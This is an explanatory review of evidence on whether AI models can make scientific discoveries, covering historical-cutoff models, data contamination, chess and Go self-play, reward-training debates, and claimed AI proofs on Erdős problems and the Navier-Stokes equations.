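The researchers counted a training example as once-seen if no other example used the same combination of elements. They built equally large training sets in which the share of once-seen examples ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The models first learned from 10,000 formulas, then from 4,000 examples with explanations that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had written for the known answers. An answer counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded formula exactly. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-20b with 16 attempts at each material.

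| Once-seen share of training examples | Materials found, with atom positions given | Materials found, with atom positions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

In the second science, each model received a 200-base stretch of DNA and had to find the single edit that would change the DNA's activity by specified amounts in three types of human cell. Here a training example counted as once-seen if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other. Both models again found more correct answers as the share of once-seen examples rose, whether they had one attempt or 16.

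Further experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. A training set with more once-seen combinations usually has more variety, so the researchers held variety constant by giving every set 5,000 combinations of elements in 10,000 examples. Discoveries still increased with the once-seen share. Giving gpt-oss-20b more time to reason improved its results at every level, but the trend remained. When the researchers trained it on the same examples three or five times, calibration error rose with the once-seen share and the benefit disappeared, as the theory predicts. Training on DNA alone did not help with materials, but adding DNA examples with a high once-seen share to the materials examples generally did.

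The prediction held up well, but the main test does not confirm the mechanism behind the theorems. On unseen materials from the 2024 version of the database, correct and incorrect new answers both increased with the once-seen share, as the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, 98 to 99% of the answers were new regardless of the share, so the once-seen examples helped by making more of the new answers correct, not by making the model produce more new answers. The researchers explain that the 2025 materials differ considerably from the training examples, and the theorems apply only to new statements from the same source. Perhaps varied examples gave the models better practice at inferring formulas from rules of chemistry.

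The results are also limited evidence about the largest discoveries. Somebody had already recorded every material in the test, so the model went beyond its training data but not beyond human knowledge. Knowing the elements and the positions of the atoms made the task much easier than finding an unknown material from scratch. Still, 72% of the test materials used combinations of elements absent from the added training data, so the model could not have succeeded with those materials by looking up a similar formula with the same elements.

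### Search guided by a checker

The theorems describe a much simpler situation than how people actually use models. They assume a source that never changes, training documents drawn from it independently, at most one factual statement in each document, and no false statements. The ceiling and floor also require the model's probabilities to separate frontier statements from those it has already seen. The theorems concern a single statement that the model produces without a prompt, and nothing happens to it afterwards.

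A system can make many attempts and discard the failures. At the floor in the worked example, 500 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one discovery. The ceiling limits how often a draw succeeds, but not how many draws a system can make. If the checker is reliable and easy to run, even a low success rate can yield a steady supply of results. The system can also add each confirmed result to its premises, which may make further statements plausible and extend the frontier.

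Training by trial and reward weakens the bounds further because it moves a model away from the distribution of its source. The resulting calibration error raises the ceiling and lowers the floor. If the error in the worked example were 0.5 instead of 0.02, the ceiling would rise to about 0.37 and the floor would fall below zero, where it guarantees nothing. A model trained this way might discover far more or far less than an imitator of human text, and the theorems don't determine which.

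Zahavy discusses two Google DeepMind systems that combine search with checking. AlphaProof looks for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly changes computer programs and keeps the versions that score better. Zahavy accepts that such systems are powerful, but argues that they work within a framework people set and need a score to measure their progress. Einstein had no such score when he began developing general relativity in 1907. Astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight by the Sun, a decisive test of the theory, until years after he had finished it.

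## Experiments that restrict what a system has learned

The theorems do not settle how far a trained model can go, so researchers have turned to experiments. An ordinary language model is a poor subject because it was trained on so much text that any good answer may have come from that text. Experimenters therefore limit what a system learns from, or disguise material it has already learned, and look for successes that the remaining material cannot explain.

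### Hassabis's test

Hassabis has made the most ambitious proposal, which is to train a system only on the knowledge available in 1911 and test whether it arrives at general relativity. According to the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said in February 2026 that a system able to do this would be AGI.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a formal procedure in which a committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one. The system then receives a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough and nothing later. The secrecy makes it harder for developers to steer a system towards one famous answer. An earlier proposal, also called *The Einstein Test* (2025), treats success as a strong sign of superintelligence, a higher label than the one Hassabis uses.

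The cutoff year affects what the test would measure. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A complete library of 1911 would therefore already contain the step that Zahavy thinks language models cannot make. The system would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which took Einstein four more years, but testing whether it could make the earlier step would require a cutoff of about 1906.

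### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a similar experiment on a small scale. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1900. Hla described observations that the physics of the time could not explain and asked the model to account for them. He also gave it the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein connect gravity with acceleration, according to *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026).

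One prompt concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones, and light below a certain frequency releases none, however bright it is. Neither fact makes sense if light is a continuous wave that delivers its energy steadily. In 1905 Einstein explained both by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets, and that each packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency. In one answer GPT-1900 described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which resembles the first half of Einstein's proposal. Most of its attempts failed, and Hla himself doubted that it understood the physics.

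Even the good answer may reflect modern knowledge. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models were trained on texts about photons, so their answers could favour that kind of explanation without using the word. The prompts may also have hinted at the answer, as with Co-Scientist.

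The failures are just as hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on multiple-choice questions in school science. On the harder set, GPT-1900 scored 23.9% before its instruction training, about the same as random guessing among four options. A model this weak had little chance of developing quantum physics, even if its training data made that possible. Unfamiliar modern wording explains some of the weakness, but probably not much. On a separate test of everyday reasoning, rewriting the questions in the style of the 1800s raised its score only from 32.3% to 36.0%.

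GPT-1900 also learned only from English, while Riemann, Planck and Einstein published their decisive work in German. Hla's model card *GPT-1905* describes a sister model with a later cutoff, trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its training text includes information about Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but is also in English. A fair version of Hassabis's test would need scientific literature in several languages.

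### Talkie-1930 and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie-1930, a larger historical model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern model with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on text from the web. Any difference between the two should therefore come from the data.

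The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans account for part of the remaining difference. In a separate comparison, text from ordinary scanning software gave a model only 30% of the benefit of the same text transcribed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

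Their most informative test was in programming, because Python did not exist in 1930. The researchers showed Talkie a few Python functions as examples, then gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved far fewer than the twin, although the historical models improved slowly as they got larger. All of its correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

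Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. The result goes beyond retrieval because the answer was in neither the old books nor the prompt. But with 100 attempts, one right character could also be a lucky variation.

### Later facts in old training data

Talkie's training data turned out to contain facts from after its cutoff date. A smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The full-size model gave details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The researchers had filtered the collection for anachronisms, but some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes.

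Luo and colleagues tested historical models for knowledge from after their cutoff dates by asking them about 1,744 events. By a lenient standard, the conversational version of Talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. Even at a rate that low, a single leaked page could spoil a test of discovery if it contained the answer. Luo and colleagues also found traces of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 in their own model, which has a 1913 cutoff. Both came from serials that the filter had dated by the year the series began.

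This fault could ruin Hassabis's test in particular. The *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* began in 1827, and in 1916 the astronomer Willem de Sitter published an account of general relativity in it, in English. If a filter dated every volume of the journal to 1827, the model's training data could include the theory it was supposed to invent.

Old Chinese texts are harder still, because many digital collections give no publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a first attempt that assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection, but a new check still found at least four books apparently written after 1840. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this contamination, so a developer cannot establish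 that the training data contains nothing written after the cutoff just by testing the model.

Later stages of training can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used one modern model to rate Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Willison (2026), in a post on *Introducing talkie*, therefore considers the conversational version less pure than the original. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this influence by drawing the answers for their instruction training from old documents. Apart from common words such as "the", each answer could use only words from its source passage. Their model followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, so the influence of modern models is at least partly avoidable.

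### The same disputes with and without names

Another way to control for memory is to disguise a familiar case before giving it to a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this with five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented. In each, a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing physics. For example, Einstein's relativity dropped the ether, an undetectable medium that Hendrik Lorentz had kept. The model was given each dispute 12 times with the original names, 12 times with every name replaced, and 12 times with the names replaced and the statistics removed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

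| Dispute | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy, or dust that dims distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity, or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that the model behaved on these cases as though it was recalling the outcome rather than judging the arguments. Relativity seems to be an exception that still supports this conclusion, because its formula is recognisable whatever letters stand for the quantities.

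The invented disputes make this explanation less convincing. The model gave 52 correct answers out of 60 with names and 29 without, and 14 of the 23 lost answers came from the two invented cases. The model can't simply have remembered who won those disputes, because they never happened. A more likely reason is that scientific terms carry meaning. A person could also reason better about "dust" and "brightness" than about two meaningless labels. The disguise removed both memory and meaning, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Five disputes are also a very small sample, even if the model answers each one many times.

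### Findings newer than the model

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a biology benchmark that keeps the scientific terms but uses results published after the models' release. The questions came from abstracts in leading journals across 12 fields. One language model turned each abstract into a question and a reference answer, and a model also filtered out poor questions and scored the responses from 1 to 5. The benchmark had 4,231 questions for December 2025 and 3,791 for January 2026. Three biologists checked samples and largely agreed with the automatic judgements.

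The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored low overall, but those that reasoned before answering got more than 90% on an established test of textbook biology. Searching earlier papers helped little, but systems that alternated between reasoning and searching did somewhat better. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are good at retrieving established facts but weak at deriving new ones. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

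A question about how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer shows why the conclusion is too strong. The reference answer was that brusatol binds to an enzyme called P4HA2 and causes the cell to break it down, which triggers further effects. The model's answer was that brusatol blocks NRF2, a protein that protects cells from damage, as a biologist would expect from earlier research. The researchers discovered the role of P4HA2 through experiments, and it may have been impossible to deduce from earlier papers. A compound can also work in more than one way, so the model's answer may also be correct. As in the MYCIN trial, the marking could count a correct alternative as an error.

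Other questions were too easy to count as discovery. One asked for the main ways cancer cells escape the immune system, and the reference answer listed mechanisms biologists had known for years. A better benchmark would separate questions that could be answered using earlier papers from those that needed a new measurement. It would also put all the questions to biologists who had not seen the results, because a system's low score is hard to interpret unless we know how well people would do.

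### Invented worlds

Experimenters can avoid leaked answers by inventing the world a system has to explain. *Science and Technology Daily* describes a test by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model learned something about the systems but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one.

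This is good evidence that a model can learn useful patterns without finding the simple rule behind them. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose systems, because Newton had more than a list of orbits to work from, including knowledge of falling bodies, Kepler's laws and a great deal of mathematics. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has tried a richer design, in which its system Albert uses virtual instruments to investigate worlds that share some features of physics, chemistry and biology but follow completely different laws. A system in such a world cannot look up the laws, though it can still use general methods of investigation that it learned from people.

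### A chess player better than its teachers

Some older experiments used games, where researchers could measure precisely whether a system had gone beyond its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the next move in online chess games between players rated 1000 or lower. When the model always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it performed at a rating of about 1500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95% against them.

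The improvement came from averaging out mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the other 60% split evenly among three blunders, 20% each. A model that imitates the players exactly will find the best move 40% of the time. If it always chooses the most popular move, it will get this position right every time, although no single player in the data is that reliable.

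The method works only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same blunder in a position, that blunder is the most common move, and the model will always play it. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 surpassed those players, while a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not. They suggest that the stronger players' games were not varied enough for the model to surpass them.

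Averaging can therefore make an imitator better than its sources. This is still consistent with Farrell and colleagues' version of the search view, since a market price also combines many imperfect judgements into a better one. The chess model made good moves more consistently, but averaging would not produce an idea that all the players had missed.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates this from two other ways a model can beat its teachers. The model may follow whichever expert is reliable on each subject, or it may combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. Swanson's fish-oil argument takes this last form, the only one of the three that gives an answer nobody had.

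### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go without human examples. It started with the rules and a neural network that played at random. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to prefer the moves the search had chosen and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

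*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that a Go program beat an earlier version 100 games to 0 after playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days. The earlier version had learned partly from human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The two programs differed in several ways, so the score alone doesn't show that human games were a handicap.

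The researchers therefore ran a closer comparison, training a network of the same design on expert human games. This network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but within a day the self-taught program was winning against it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard opening sequences and later came to prefer some that were not part of the human tradition. (Other researchers have since taught chess grandmasters some of the concepts that AlphaZero, its successor, learned.)

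AlphaGo Zero is a clear case of a machine making discoveries beyond the human record. Go is a very favourable setting for this, because its rules provide an easy and certain check on the result of every game. AlphaGo Zero also played only Go, so its success supports only part of the no-ceiling view.

### Does training by reward add ability?

Developers use a related method to train language models, rewarding them for solving problems with checkable answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether this training gives models new abilities. They compared models before and after the training, mainly on mathematics and programming. Each model had many attempts at each problem, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

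The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and generally solved more problems. For example, if the original model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reward training might raise the 1% to 60%, which is a great practical improvement, but the original model could already solve that problem. Training could even make the model abandon a rare approach that some other problem needed. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly sharpens abilities that the original model already has.

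Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct, and the advantage of reward training then persisted over many attempts. Yue and colleagues also found their pattern in programming, where lucky guesses are a less likely explanation because a program has to pass a set of tests.

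Longer training also changed the result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the starting knowledge more tightly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that the model could not have seen them before. After the model had learned the single operations, the researchers rewarded it for working out the result of two in a row, and it improved on longer chains that it had never practised. It did not improve in this way when it was rewarded only for single operations, or when it was trained to imitate correct solutions to the two-step problems. In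 this case, reward training taught the model the new skill of combining operations it already knew.

These results conflict less than the dispute suggests, because reward training needs an occasional success to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will contain a success only about one time in 600, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) found in controlled experiments that reward training extended a model's abilities when the problems were slightly beyond what it could already do. Problems that were too easy mainly sharpened existing skills, and those that were too hard gave little benefit.

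The distinction between sharpening existing skills and adding new ones is also less clear than it sounds. Random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, but nobody would say that a random typist can do mathematics. AlphaGo Zero started with random play and became the strongest Go player in the world over millions of games by repeatedly making its better moves more likely. A single round of reward training may add little to a language model, while many rounds on gradually harder problems could add a great deal. The experiments described here used fairly small models, so they show that reward training can add skills but not how far it can go.

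### The problem of scale

Historical models are small because little old text survives in digital form. GPT-1900 learned from about 22 billion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 learned from about 36 trillion, more than 1,600 times as many. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Unless training methods make much better use of limited data, nobody will be able to train a model of 2026 quality on only the text that existed in 1911.

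A failure by a small historical model is therefore weak evidence about large ones, particularly when the small model also does badly at school science. A large modern model may have the necessary ability, but its training data describes relativity many times, and disguising the names doesn't reliably hide the theory. A success by a future historical model would be much more informative than the failures so far, provided its developers could show that the training data contained nothing from after the cutoff date. That will be harder with larger collections, because there will be more text to check. An unsolved problem avoids both difficulties, since the largest model can attempt it and no text contains the answer.

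## Mathematics: new results and rediscovered ones

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of discovery because a proof is either right or wrong and mathematicians can search earlier work for the answer. Judging a machine's solution requires knowing how much of it was already published, what the system added, how much people guided the system, and how the solution was checked. These details differ greatly between the 2025 and 2026 announcements.

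### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had found solutions that already existed in the literature. Weil later deleted the post.

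The confusion came from the word "open". Bloom lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, but someone may have already published one, perhaps in a paper on another subject or in terms that hide the connection. GPT-5 retrieved existing solutions rather than producing new ones. Those solutions were useful in the same way as the neglected magnesium papers that Swanson brought to doctors' attention.

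Mathematicians have since tracked new results and rediscovered ones separately. A public list that Terence Tao started sorts AI contributions into solutions with no known predecessor, solutions that turned out to have one, and literature searches. Entries in the first group are provisional, since someone may still find an earlier solution. Bloom's site also gives each problem a comment thread, so readers can see who contributed what. A Quanta Magazine article on the Erdős problems describes one thread in which a contributor named van Doorn posted progress he had made on Problem 1102 without AI.

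The best-known AI result on an Erdős problem disproves a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has at most four neighbours at that distance. With a spacing of one-fifth it can have 12, because 3² + 4² = 5², so a move of three steps across and four up also covers exactly one unit. Suitable finer grids allow more neighbours, but the number grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed c above zero, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+c) once n is large enough.

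In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample, showing that for some fixed c there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed n^(1+c). OpenAI was evaluating the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered this the most significant example yet of AI solving a math problem.

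### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and C and D are that a flow with a suitable smooth force can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September.

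The outside force is essential to the proof. The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u = f,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f the force. Someone who wants a flow that blows up can simply write one down, put it into the left-hand side and call the result the force. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, describe OpenAI's force in just this way, as what the constructed flow leaves over. The difficulty is that the terms on the left grow without limit along with the velocity, so the force normally does too, and the prize rules require it to stay smooth. The terms therefore have to cancel almost perfectly.

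OpenAI's system built its flow around a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives formulas that show how the speed can become infinite while the energy does not. Whenever the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes roughly ten times as fast, a tenth as wide and slightly more than a tenth as long. Its volume falls by a factor of nearly 1,000 while the square of its speed rises by a factor of about 100, so its kinetic energy falls by a factor of almost ten. The vortex alone would need a rough force, so the construction adds rapid pulses around the core, and their average effect cancels the rough part.

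Much of the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combine an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, and theirs was too rough for the prize. The missing step was a cascade with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

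Two competing groups then used language models to take that step. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year extending the Spanish pair's method. On 7 September they announced a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result about 12 hours later.

OpenAI's system contributed ideas of its own. Lei and Ren, specialists at Fudan University, wrote a two-part explanation of the proof before simplifying it. In the first part, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), they call the proof a major advance and claim no original contribution. Their later paper credits OpenAI with two ideas that they reuse. One is a way to change the flow in one region without disturbing the rest, by keeping five cumulative totals the same. The other is a set of conditions under which just two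 families of pulses can cancel the rough part of the force.

People also guided the work heavily. OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof was ready about 88 hours after the effort began. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

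The rumour was useful information, because a company is far more willing to spend millions on a problem if it thinks somebody has just shown that the problem can be solved. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) commented that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems current methods can solve, and that people had already done this part for Navier–Stokes. This seems right, but the system still had a great deal to do, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa knew the approach better than anyone and had not completed it.

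OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the same job would take people about 132,800 hours, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a page of an undergraduate textbook. But the computer's check applies only to the Lean version. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Lei and Ren's self-contained proof, published in November, is therefore valuable as separate support for the written argument.

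The result was also narrower than many headlines suggested. Most specialists had been trying to make the fluid blow up without an outside force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the Clay problem was settled but the most important problem was not. Constantin and colleagues proved that a flow with the main features of OpenAI's cannot blow up if there is no force near the singular point, or if the force is analytic, meaning its values in any small region fix its values everywhere else. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, because it switches on and off.

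So the system settled the question as the Clay Institute had written it, by a route few people had worked on. The result is still a discovery, but a weaker example of succeeding where a whole field had failed. Lei and Ren note that Alpöge and Buckmaster have since announced a blowup without any force, using a different kind of flow. According to Torres, Tao described an AI-assisted Navier–Stokes proof announced on 20 November as readable but incomplete.

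### Hundreds of results from short prompts

Heavy guidance can't explain most of the results OpenAI published a month later. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. Quanta Magazine later counted 377 results, according to Torres. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, while Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all" did. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the computing used was equivalent, on average, to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000 a result, but stress that the estimate is very rough.

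OpenAI counts about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) as fully solved and says the model settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying many cases, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many at once.

The model attempted about 4,000 problems that, as far as anyone knew, no person had solved. It made publishable progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. Even these low rates gave hundreds of new results.

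One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edge that narrows further up the strip. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

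It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^80 this is roughly 10^70, while the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and the Anthropic model Claude proved in November, gives roughly 10^40. The October proof is 199 pages long, and OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. Leech and colleagues report that the proof has a Lean version and that someone outside the company has repeated the check.

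Another result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution (here, x = 3 and y = 5). Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can always give the right answer for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions remained open. The natural plan was to find equations in fractions that single out the whole numbers, because any algorithm for fractions would then also solve the whole-number problem, which is impossible. Nobody had found such equations, and the model's 62-page proof doesn't use any.

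The October results have been checked unevenly. The proof about fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could undermine it. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. According to Torres, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in November that many of the results had still not gone through the standard tests for AI-written Lean proofs.

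### Mossel's objection

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026), published before the Navier–Stokes proof, argues that nobody outside the AI companies can establish that a result like these is new. The model may have constructed the proof by reasoning, or it may have plagiarized something similar that it had read. Outsiders can't check because the training data is secret. Even if they could search the data, they might miss a version of the proof written in another language or in different terms.

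Mossel adds that companies keep changing their models, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment, and that people may have supplied much of the answer in their prompts. Companies also tend to report only their successes. Mossel concludes that claims of machine reasoning can't be refuted and so are not yet scientific. He wants developers to publish four things with every claimed discovery, and OpenAI has supplied only part of the fourth.

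| What Mossel asks for | What it would show | What OpenAI published in September and October |
|---|---|---|
| The training code | How the model came to have its abilities | Nothing |
| The training data, in searchable form | Whether the model had read the answer | Nothing |
| The model itself | Whether others get the same result | Nothing, since the model was for internal use |
| The full record of prompts and replies | How much people contributed | An account of the Navier–Stokes prompting; prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten October results |

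For a famous problem, though, an answer hidden in the training data is much less likely than Mossel suggests. For the data to have contained a complete proof about Navier–Stokes, someone would have had to write it and put it where a company could collect it, without claiming the $1 million prize or attracting any specialist's notice. The same applies to the unit-distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years.

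The worry is much more serious for obscure problems. A minor Erdős problem is quite likely to have a forgotten solution, and the announcement of October 2025 rested on ten such solutions. The 372 problems of October 2026 probably vary in how obscure they are. Somebody may well find earlier solutions to a few of the less-studied ones, but a forgotten solution could hardly explain a new zero-free strip for the zeta function.

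Private material is a more plausible source than a forgotten paper. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products during their project, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* quotes a stronger denial, that it was impossible for Buckmaster's recent prompts to have influenced the system, even through training.

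Outsiders can't check either statement, which is Mossel's complaint. But even in the worst case, the Navier–Stokes proof would not be a copy. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Their drafts could have provided valuable methods and a strong hint about where to look, but not a finished proof of the result OpenAI announced.

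Other tests avoid part of the problem by using questions whose answers nobody has published. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge made up of ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct, and even five correct proofs would be hard to explain as retrieval. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, took the challenge as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians, though later results soon made that verdict look dated.

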